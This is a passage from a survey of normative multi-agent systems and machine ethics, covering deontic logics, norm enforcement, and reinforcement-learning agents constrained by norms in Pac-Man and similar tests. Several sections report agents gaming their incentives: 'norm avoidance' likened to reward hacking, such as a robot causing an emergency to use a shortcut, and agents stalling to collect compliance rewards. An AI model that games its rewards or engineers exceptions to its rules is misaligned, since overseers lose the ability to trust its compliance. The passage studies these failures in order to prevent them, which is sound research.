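- *Check norm:* the inspecting authority should carry out random checks every two months.
- *Reaction norm:* if a hospital's allocation process uses racial data, the hospital has to pay a fine.

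The reaction norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Inspectors can break the check norm by not inspecting. A second group of officials could supervise them, but then someone would have to supervise those officials.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe the relationship between an agent and an enforcer as a game. After the agent obeys or violates a norm, the enforcer rewards or punishes it. The enforcer commits a violation of its own by rewarding a violation or punishing obedience. In this table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the enforcer's:

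| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer neglects its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer is better off doing its duty whatever the agent does, so the agent is better off obeying. The only stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, is therefore the one where both comply. But this depends on the enforcer's payoffs, so someone has to make sure that it loses by neglecting its duty. If the enforcer gained from a bribe, the agent could violate the norm safely.

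The series of supervisors can end with a level at which the designer makes violations impossible, or with one whose violations go unpunished. Human institutions often choose the second option. For example, a supreme court's rulings are final even if they are wrong. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre also mention a proposal by Boella and van der Torre to have enforcers check one another, which works only if they do not collude.

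Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum thought in 2007 that an electronic institution needs only one level of enforcement, because its designer can program a reliable referee. They added that this might change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. An outside agent has its own owner and goals, so the institution cannot assume the agent will do its duty.

### Combining the two methods

Most institutions will probably regiment a few norms and regulate the rest, as the station program does. The programming language of Hübner, Boissier and Bordini also supports both, with obligations that agents can leave unfulfilled and regimented norms that they cannot break. Dastani and colleagues do not assume that agents can reason about norms, so an agent may learn about a fine only by paying it. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connect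 agents that can reason about norms to a shared record of the norms and sanctions in force.

Designers can test whether such a system works as intended. Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues use a model checker to verify that a program regiments or enforces its norms. A program can pass this test and still set fines too small to deter violations. Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* therefore checks whether norms and sanctions produce the intended behaviour. It uses mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how rules affect the choices of self-interested agents.

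A system can also let an agent act and then undo the result if it is unacceptable. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of a rule against throwing a six. Nobody can control how a die lands, so the only way to prevent sixes in advance is to forbid throwing it. A computer game could instead allow the throw and cancel it if a six comes up. Databases do something similar when they reverse an update that conflicts with another. But this does not work for acts that cannot be undone, such as telling someone a secret.

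Another approach is to block violations whenever there is a lawful alternative. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that checks each action a learning agent chooses and replaces it only if it would violate a norm. If every available action violates a norm, the supervisor selects the lesser evil and records the violation. A rescue robot with such a supervisor could still save one of the twins. The supervisor applies the norms while the agent is running, so a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

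Some agents get around norms without violating them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a high score without doing what its designer wanted. An agent can avoid a norm by creating circumstances in which the norm no longer applies, like the guest who leaves her coffee machine on so that she will have to leave the party. Suppose a delivery robot may enter a restricted area only in an emergency, and it causes one so that it can take a shortcut. A barrier that opens in emergencies will let the robot through, and an inspector who checks only whether there was an emergency will not fine it. The designer needs another norm against causing emergencies, and a way to detect who caused them.

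## Machine ethics: programs that reason about their obligations

A ticket barrier prevents violations without reasoning about obligations. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how machines could behave ethically, have also built programs that derive obligations from stated principles. The philosopher James Moor distinguished *implicit* ethical agents, which are designed to avoid wrong acts, from *explicit* ones, which use their own reasoning to distinguish right from wrong.

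The main alternative is to let an agent learn from examples or penalties. Alcaraz grants that learning works better in large and uncertain environments, but nobody can say exactly what the agent has learned, or which norm it will favour in a conflict. If a program derives its obligations from written principles, an inspector can read the principles and check each step. Engineers can sometimes also prove in advance that the program will never choose a certain kind of act.

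### Early systems

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using theorem provers to certify that robots behave ethically. Their example was a hospital where one robot could end a patient's life support and another could withhold an expensive painkiller. They formalized several ethical codes in a version of Horty's logic of choices and used a prover to work out what the robots would do under each.

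Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor* (2009) was meant for armed robots. It checked each proposed attack against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked attacks that broke them. In one simulation, the governor withheld permission to fire on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery.

Louise Dennis and colleagues (2016) considered a pilotless aircraft that may have no harmless option, for instance in an emergency landing. Their program ranks ethical principles and chooses the plan with the least serious breach. They used a model checker to verify that it always chooses this way, given its information about the situation.

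In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) class Arkin's and Dennis's systems as implicit ethical agents. They also doubt that a formal proof is a sufficient explanation. A regulator may be able to follow one, but most people affected by the decision cannot.

### LogiKEy: one set of norms, several logics

The obligations a program derives can depend on the logic it uses. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a method for testing different deontic logics with the same software. The method has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal theories that use them, and the applications.

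LogiKEy translates every deontic logic into *higher-order logic*, in which one can generalize about properties and functions as well as individual objects. A sentence becomes the property of being a possible world where that sentence is true. For Åqvist's system E, the translation also includes the ranking of worlds and the rule for O(B|A). The definitions take about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The user can then write ordinary deontic formulas, while existing theorem provers search for proofs and a program called Nitpick searches for models and counterexamples.

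In an exercise on the four SDL versions of Chisholm's story, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that replacing SDL with a logic of conditional obligation requires one more translation but no new tool.

Benzmüller and colleagues tested both logics on an example from data protection:

- A firm ought to process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
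- If it processes data lawfully, it ought to keep them, because of an agreement with the customer.
- It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

This is Chisholm's paradox again. In SDL, the provers derived a duty to erase the data, a duty to keep them and, by deontic explosion, a duty to kill someone called Mary. In system E, Nitpick found a model of all the norms and facts, and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

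System E lacks factual detachment, so the firm's duty to erase Peter's data remains conditional on unlawful processing, even after the firm has processed them unlawfully. Given only that the law protects the data, deontic detachment implies that the firm ought to keep them. To determine what the firm should do after the breach, a compliance program built on E would therefore have to include the breach in the condition of its query.

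Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often does not matter in practice, but some logics cause trouble. For example, Nitpick failed on a student's translation of a temporal STIT logic, because that logic needs infinite models and Nitpick examines only finite ones. The method has worked on real legislation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reports that SDL was adequate for the act's list of prohibited AI systems, and also encodes some of the act's contrary-to-duty rules in a logic of conditional obligation.

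### Jiminy: arguments from several stakeholders

The people whom a machine affects may want it to follow different norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose an adviser, named after Pinocchio's companion, that combines norms from several stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The norms and observations produce five arguments:

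| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not alert the police, because bad behaviour is a matter for the parents once they know of it | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Alert the police, because the smoking is illegal | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not alert the police, because customers deserve privacy unless the law requires a report | Customers' good, privacy |
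| D | Child | If the smoking is medical, it does not follow that it is illegal | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

A and B attack each other, as do B and C. D attacks B by denying one of its steps, and E attacks D. A set of arguments is *admissible* if none of its members attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. The two admissible sets that cannot be enlarged are {B, E}, on which the home should call the police, and {A, C, E}, on which it should not.

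If the smoking were medical, E would no longer apply and nothing would attack D. B would then fail, leaving A, C and D as the only largest set. The arguments alone would be enough to determine that the home would not call the police.

For recreational smoking, the home needs a ranking of values. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre assume this one, from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health. They consider two rules for comparing sets of values. With this ranking, the first amounts to comparing the most important value on each side. Legality ranks highest, so the home calls the police. The second amounts to comparing the least important value, which is health on both sides, so the result is a tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first rule would favour the parents.

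The 2023 version has no fixed ranking of values. It goes through up to four levels and can stop as soon as no dilemma remains:

1. Apply each stakeholder's norms separately and compare the results.
2. Put all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. Merge the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. Apply further norms about which stakeholder takes precedence in this situation.

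Liao and colleagues illustrate the levels with a smart speaker that picks up signs of a grave danger to society. Merging the norms adds to the conflict, because the manufacturer's norms classify it as a business in Norway and the law requires such businesses to obey the European Union's data protection regulation. Together, these norms produce a new argument against the manufacturer's own wish to collect data without permission. At the fourth level, the law takes precedence over the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and over the household because of the danger. The speaker should therefore report the danger, obey the law and the data protection regulation, and not protect its users' privacy. This is an odd way to obey a data protection law, and it follows only because the example stipulates that complying with the law and protecting privacy are incompatible.

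Like constrained input/output logic, Jiminy leaves violated obligations out of its recommendations. Because of Chisholm's and Forrester's paradoxes, it also excludes deontic detachment.

### Changing the rules in conversation

Jiminy's stakeholders write their norms in advance, but people often change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a program that accepts new norms in English and checks its plans against them. In the paper's main example, a woman called Karli keeps revising what the program may tell her family about her health.

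The program records when each norm applies, which behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden. For private information, it treats everything as forbidden until Karli allows it. A permission then prevails over a conflicting prohibition only if Karli stated it later *and* it covers nothing that the prohibition does not. The results for four pairs of statements are:

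| Permission | Prohibition | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell my husband my prescriptions | Do not share my medical records | Permission | The program may tell her husband |
| Share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | Prohibition | It may not tell her children |
| Share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | Either | It may share the records, but not tell her husband her prescriptions |
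| Share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | Either | It may share the records unless this upsets her husband |

Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same behaviour both permitted and forbidden. The rules also favour caution. In the second row, a later general ban cancels an earlier specific permission, although a specific rule normally overrides a general one. If Karli reconciles with her husband and says "You may share my medical records", her old ban on telling him about her prescriptions remains until she gives a permission that is at least as specific.

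The program uses norms only to check whether a plan is permitted before carrying it out. If Karli says "You *must* share my health conditions with my children", the program may tell them but does not acquire a goal of doing so. It therefore cannot recognise a failure to tell them as a violation, and a duty to apologise afterwards would only permit an apology. This design is suitable for preventing leaks, but it leaves out most of what contrary-to-duty obligations are for.

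Olson and colleagues tested the method in SocialBot, a dialogue program that answers questions about other users' tastes. They constructed 1,536 short dialogues to cover the possible combinations of preferences, norms and questions. In each, one user states two preferences and two norms, and someone then asks what that user likes. SocialBot gave the correct answer every time.

However, Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, then adds "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and "You may share my preferences about juice". When Socrates asks what Plato likes, their correct answer is "I can't say". This follows from the rules, because the permission covers telling anyone about juice and so is not narrower than the ban. But Plato could easily have meant juice as an exception. The perfect score shows that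 the program applies the rules correctly to simple English sentences, but not that the rules match what people mean. Olson and colleagues are collecting real conversations, which would be a better test. They also note that SocialBot was tested on only one kind of action and cannot weigh one person's norms against another's.

### Objections to rule-based machine ethics

Someone has to supply the principles and rank them. In the smart-home example, the ranking determines whether the police come, and Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre take that ranking as given. They expect it to come from the authorities that certify a device, or from the user if the device can do little harm. They also worry that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could have an unfair advantage. The 2023 paper raises the question of who would buy a device that reported every crime its user committed,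 yet a home that ranks legality first would report the child.

A defender can reply that any machine that acts among people favours some interests over others, and that critics can at least see a written ranking. In a summary of the later work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that stakeholders change during a device's life. If the device stores each stakeholder's norms separately, its operator can add or remove a stakeholder and trace which stakeholders supported each decision. These are good reasons to write the ranking down, but a written ranking can still be unfair.

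Writing norms by hand is also slow, especially when they have many exceptions. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for and against applying a norm. People can still read the results, but somebody has to check that the extracted reasons are good and not just common.

A second difficulty is that the logic starts from sentences such as "a child is smoking marijuana", but a house has only camera images and readings from air sensors. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre assume that the system can translate this data into such sentences. Argument E even requires it to identify why the child is smoking. If the translation is wrong, a valid derivation can still send the police to the wrong house. The proof about the pilotless aircraft is similarly limited, since it covers the program's choices but not the accuracy of its beliefs.

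Keeping the reasoner separate from the rest of the system helps somewhat. In Benzmüller and colleagues' design, the reasoner checks each critical action before the machine carries it out, whether a learned model or an ordinary planner suggested it. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the facts or the norms were wrong. Formal argumentation also allows new evidence to defeat an earlier factual claim. But neither method determines what the home should do if there is a 60% chance that the smoke is marijuana, and Jiminy's designers left probabilistic reasoning for later work.

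A consistent derivation from accurate facts can still be unethical. "Kill Mary" is a consistent norm, and LogiKEy rejected it only because nobody had included it in the premises. One response is to derive the norms from something every agent must accept. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being needed to pursue it, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to every other agent. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded this argument in LogiKEy. The provers helped them find and repair some minor gaps in it, and Isabelle then verified the conclusion.

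The verification shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the encoded premises, which include assumptions linking what an agent needs to what others ought not to interfere with. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades and can still reject its premises, but they now know exactly which assumptions to attack. They can also attack the logic, because the proof uses an extension of Carmo and Jones's system, whose axioms have the unwelcome consequences that Kjos-Hanssen found. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could answer by repeating the proof in another logic, and Benzmüller and colleagues list STIT logic as one to try.

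## Training and steering agents by explicit norms

A program that derives its obligations from written principles must still act in an environment that nobody has fully described. Many agents learn to do this by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its state and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A *policy* selects an action for each state, and the agent tries to learn the policy that earns the most reward in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, 100 points ten steps away are worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 points. In *Q-learning*, the agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates as it goes.

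Nothing in this procedure refers to norms, so an agent rewarded for a forbidden act will learn to do it. A designer can either let a separate program overrule the trained agent or change the rewards so that the agent learns to comply. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have tried both, mostly with Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, loses 1 for each step and gains 500 for clearing the maze. If he collides with a ghost, he loses 500 points and the game ends. But when he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he earns 200 points for each scared ghost he eats. The main norm in the experiments forbids eating scared ghosts.

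### Filtering a trained agent's moves

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds a supervisor that checks the moves of a trained agent playing Pac-Man before it makes them. At every step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic determines which moves the norms forbid, and the agent takes the highest-valued of the remaining moves.

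"Do not eat ghosts" does not mention moves, so the supervisor also needs rules about which moves count as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or right next to that cell. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may go elsewhere.

When the norms forbid every move, the supervisor finds the lesser evil by scoring each move. It assumes the move is obligatory, then subtracts the number of rules this assumption defeats from the number that apply. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest score. This is fast because Pac-Man never has more than five moves. But every rule has the same weight, so breaking one serious norm scores better than breaking two trivial ones.

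In their 2022 study, Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000:

| Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Forbids eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |

Pac-Man won as often as before, and the points it lost were mainly those for eating ghosts. Most of the remaining violations were unavoidable. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man lacks a lawful move only when scared ghosts block both ends of a corridor or when one blocks the only way out of a dead end.

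A version that protected only the blue ghost failed in another way. Pac-Man moved onto a power pellet just as the blue ghost entered the same cell. The supervisor had correctly found that the ghost was not scared before the move, but the move itself made it scared, so Pac-Man ate it. After a new norm prohibited entering cells with power pellets when a ghost was near, the problem did not occur in 100 games. This is weak evidence for the norm, because an agent with more training ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without it.

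Adding more caution made Pac-Man perform worse. To keep the ghosts from ever becoming scared, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. Pac-Man can win without entering them, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The trained policy still favoured routes through those cells, and when the supervisor blocked them, the next-best move was sometimes to stand still, so Pac-Man could stay in place until a ghost caught it. An agent trained without a norm may not have learned to plan around it.

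The supervisor can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation modelled on Forrester's murder case: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one position from the recorded games, every move risked eating a ghost. With this rule added, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because every other move would have violated two norms instead of one.

Pac-Man committed more violations when its first breach, eating a ghost, gave it permission to eat any others for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 of each under the simple ban. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards led the agent into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The increase in violations is small enough to be due to chance, but the agent clearly benefited from the permission.

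### Why rewarding compliance teaches stalling

The *restraining bolt*, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the rewards instead. It is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A program turns each temporal formula into an automaton that tracks whether the agent's behaviour so far satisfies the formula. The agent receives an extra reward when it does.

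This works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a duty to stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. The corresponding formula is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect rewards by prolonging its journey on empty roads.

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues described a case in which no reward for compliance works. A merchant earns 50 points for gathering ore or wood and another 100 for each item it delivers to market. Cutting wood is forbidden, and the merchant receives a reward r at every step without a violation. It starts in a place where bandits attack, and has three plans:

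| Plan | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| Obey: fight free, then gather and deliver only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: fight free, then gather and deliver both | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, then lose 50 points | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

Obeying is better than disobeying only if the reward r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 when γ is 0.9. But obeying is better than stalling only if r is less than 60.0, so any reward large enough to stop the merchant cutting wood also makes stalling better than obeying.

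Penalising the agent for cutting wood, instead of rewarding it for compliance, solves the problem. Stalling then gains nothing and loses 50 points at the end, so it is always worse than obeying, and any penalty above 103.1 makes obeying the best of the three plans. This is why *normative restraining bolts* penalise violations.

Neufeld and colleagues tested them on a larger map. In one test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and to surrender its goods if bandits attacked it in one. It could not avoid the first area, so it went in and surrendered its goods, but it went around the second. It therefore followed the contrary-to-duty obligation without treating the primary one as cancelled. In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and it took a shorter but less profitable route.

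The penalties in the first test were 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for keeping the goods. Neufeld and colleagues found suitable values by trial and error. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by the violation, so its size does not measure how serious the violation is.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

Trial and error becomes harder when norms conflict, because a larger penalty for breaking one norm can lead the agent to break another. In *ordered* normative restraining bolts, the 2025 version, the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties in three steps:

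1. It learns a separate value function for each norm, which estimates how much a policy will violate that norm.
2. It finds the policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties.
3. It uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, with the agent's own task in last place.

According to AIhub, an agent that learns optimal behaviour under these penalties will violate the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. For example, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but must also reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranks higher. It crosses one dangerous area because it would otherwise be stuck, then avoids the next one, even though crossing it would have yielded more resources. The designer can also switch individual norms off and on again.

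The guarantee is valuable, but it applies only if the agent has learned optimal behaviour. The computation also used a lot of memory, up to 256 gigabytes for two norms on a small map.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Pac-Man has far too many states for this method. In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, therefore used neural networks and searched for good penalties instead of computing them. They compared two learning methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. For each set of norms, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. The norms were:

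- *Vegan:* do not eat ghosts.
- *Blue exception:* Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost.
- *Hungry:* eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *Pause:* after eating a ghost, give up a turn.

They then trained 20 new policies for each setting and tested each policy on 10,000 games. The table counts only the ghosts that Pac-Man ate in violation of the vegan norm, except in the first two rows, which count all ghosts eaten.

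| Norms | Method | Ghosts per game | Games that violate "hungry" | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Vegan, blue exception | DQN | 0.05 | – | 90% |
| Vegan, blue exception | PPO | 0.02 | – | 88% |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 12% | 82% |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 6% | 83% |
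| Vegan, hungry | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Vegan, hungry | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Vegan, blue exception, hungry | DQN | 0.21 | 17% | 89% |
| Vegan, blue exception, hungry | PPO | 0.40 | 5% | 86% |
| Vegan, hungry, pause | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% |
| Vegan, hungry, pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

The simple ban almost eliminated ghost-eating, and Pac-Man won more games than with no norms. Its average score fell from about 1,500 to between 840 and 870, mainly because it no longer earned the 200 points for eating each ghost. Neufeld and colleagues compare this with two methods that plan with answer set programs. With those methods, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game under the same ban. Those methods also need a model of how the game works.

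With the blue exception, the DQN agent ate the permitted ghost about 1.9 times per game, as often as with no norms. The PPO agent ate it only 0.7 times per game, probably because it had difficulty telling the two ghosts apart.

The vegan and hungry norms conflict, and Neufeld and colleagues gave priority to hungry. Pac-Man can obey hungry only by eating a ghost, so the ideal result is one ghost per game and no violations of hungry. PPO came close to this. DQN mostly avoided the ghosts, violated hungry in 41% of games and won only 18%, but it might have done better with penalties chosen for it, since the search for penalties had used PPO for this set of norms. Adding the blue exception resolves the conflict because eating the blue ghost then complies with both norms. With this exception, DQN won 89% of its games.

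The pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation. DQN never violated it, and PPO violated it about 3 times per 1,000 games. PPO ate only slightly more ghosts than it did without the pause, so it did not learn to treat pausing as permission to eat them. But Pac-Man loses only a turn by pausing. A remedy that required a loss as large as the merchant's surrender of its goods would be a harder test.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game. Under the simple ban, the agent ate only about one ghost per 1,000 games. With the blue exception it made more mistakes, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Training failed when the vegan and hungry norms conflicted. The penalty for violating the hungry norm comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agent could not connect that penalty with its earlier failure to eat a ghost.

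### When no option is free of risk

A strict ranking of norms has a further problem in uncertain environments. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip risks a collision and staying in the garage does not, so a car that follows the ranking strictly will never leave, whatever its passengers want.

Under a strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, no benefit could justify a self-driving car taking even a tiny added risk of one. A fixed penalty for collisions allows the risk if it is small enough. For example, if a trip is worth 1 point and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the car will go unless the penalty exceeds a million points.

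In the 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues therefore weakened the ranking. Their search scored each policy by

(average game score ÷ maximum score) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾cᵢ,

where cᵢ measures compliance with norm i on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(i) is higher for more important norms. With b set to 10, as in the experiments, compliance with one norm counts ten times as much as compliance with a norm one rank lower. As b grows, the ranking becomes stricter. For the set with the vegan norm, the blue exception and hungry, increasing b led to slightly fewer violations of hungry but many more of the vegan norm.

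The weaker ranking seems better than the strict one for most purposes, but the designer must decide how many small violations are as bad as one large one. The search may also miss good penalties. For the same set of norms, another pair reduced DQN's violations of the hungry norm from 17% of games to 8%, and its violations of the vegan norm from 0.21 per game to 0.05.

Another option is to specify how much risk is acceptable. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version of STIT logic with probabilities. A norm might be that the agent ought to see to it that, with a probability of at least 0.5, it reaches its goal without falling into a pit. The rewards represent only the agent's task, and an algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the norm:

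1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In each state, list the actions that keep the probability of compliance above the threshold.
3. Switch to the most valuable of these actions if this improves the policy.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

They prove that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no change of action in a single state would improve it. A policy that differs in several states may still be better. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at such a local optimum. Occasional random choices among the permitted actions helped it escape, but even the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

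A threshold would let the car leave the garage when the risk is low enough. However, it does not favor policies that reduce the risk further, and if no policy meets the threshold, the algorithm has no starting point. Makarova and Abbas also leave conflicts between norms for later work. Their method is therefore better suited to a single norm that the agent can satisfy than to choices between violations.

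### A robot arm that misjudges positions

Neufeld and colleagues' agents receive correct information about when a norm applies and when they have violated it, whereas a robot has to work this out from its sensors. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated arm that pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid whose centre cell is normally off limits. The arm uses a learned model to predict from camera images where each push will leave the cube, and plans up to three pushes ahead. Rules in defeasible deontic logic determine which positions are legal.

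They compared three agents that treat the law differently:

- The *ignoring* agent chooses the plan that brings the cube closest to its goal.
- The *pruning* agent discards any push that it predicts will be illegal.
- The *pricing* agent may make illegal pushes, but each one counts as a loss of half a cell's width of progress.

Pruning is a form of regimentation, and pricing resembles a fine. Each agent completed 400 episodes in which it had to move the cube to the opposite side of the grid. The last column shows how often no part of the cube illegally entered the centre cell.

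| Agent | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pricing | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Pruning | 66.2% | 65.5% |

These results do not show that pruning is better in general, because the pricing agent would probably have obeyed more often at a higher price. The pruning agent's rate was 64.7% under the full set of laws.

The pruning agent reached its goal less often because one violation could end its task. A yellow sign required it to take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube had stayed out of the centre, the sign then turned green and the centre became permitted. Otherwise the sign turned red, which created a duty to be in the centre. This duty conflicted with the ban on the centre, and a further rule resolved the conflict by requiring the arm to stop.

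Most of the pruning agent's violations came from errors in perception and prediction. The cells were 13.3 cm wide and the average error was 3.1 cm, but one push in a hundred was off by 19 cm or more. An agent with the same laws and planner but perfect information obeyed in 93% of episodes. When Waldner and colleagues added a 4 cm safety margin around the cube, the ordinary pruning agent obeyed in 88.7% of episodes, up from 64.7%, and also reached its goal more often.

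Errors affected contrary-to-duty obligations too. If the cube was illegally in the centre, the arm had to move it to the nearest legal cell. The pruning agent acquired this obligation 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, so the agent had to make up for a violation it had not committed. A compliance rate does not count these mistaken obligations.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during each episode. The change required the cube to return to its starting cell and ended any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre when the law changed in 152 of 400 episodes, and in 112 of these it had been there legally. In 114 of the 152 cases, the arm had moved it out by the next step. An agent may therefore need contrary-to-duty obligations even if it never chooses to break a rule, because a change in the law can put it in violation.

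Even accurate perception would not determine what the ban on the centre cell means. It could apply to the cube's centre point or to every part of the cube, and to its whole path or only to the places where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the pruning agent's original 400 episodes under all four readings:

| | Centre point only | Any part of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 94.8% | 65.5% |
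| Only where it comes to rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

All four are reasonable readings of the same rule, but the compliance rate varies by 32 percentage points among them. Waldner and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify how to measure compliance with each rule, so that engineers don't have to make that choice without anyone noticing. The legal reasoning took only about 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push.

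### Agents that create their own exceptions

An agent can engage in norm avoidance even when it perceives its situation accurately and its penalties are well chosen. Alcaraz gives an example from the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some people reportedly adopted dogs so they could go outside to walk them. In a Pac-Man version of the problem, the agent must not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to approach orange ghosts.

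Neither of the Vienna methods automatically prevents this. The supervisor checks only the next move, and approaching an orange ghost is legal. With restraining bolts, the exception cancels the penalty, so an agent that gains from the forbidden act may learn to bring about the exception. Banning agents from approaching orange ghosts would solve the problem in Pac-Man, but banning dog adoption would be unfair to people who simply want a dog.

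Alcaraz therefore considers how the exception arose. If something outside the agent's control caused the exception, the agent may rely on it only if it cannot reach its goal while complying with the norm. If the agent caused the exception, it must have done so while lawfully pursuing a legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. For example, someone who adopted a dog before the lockdown has done nothing wrong by walking it.

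To apply this idea, a learning agent needs a test of responsibility that does not depend on its intentions. Alcaraz has the agent estimate how likely each action is to make an exception apply later. The agent is responsible for the exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. For example, Pac-Man is responsible if it moves towards an orange ghost when it could have moved away.

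The test also covers exceptions that an agent causes by accident. A delivery robot that takes a busy street and causes an emergency there is responsible if a quieter street would have been safer. Whether the robot may then use the emergency as an exception to enter a restricted area depends on whether it could have reached its destination by the quieter street.

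## Language models and rules in ordinary language

Researchers wrote the norms for Pac-Man, the merchant and the robot arm as formulas or formal rules, but most norms exist only as prose in statutes, contracts and company policies. A large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, can take this prose as input. It could apply the rules itself or translate them into a formal language for a solver to apply.

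### Tax law, baggage fees and Prolog

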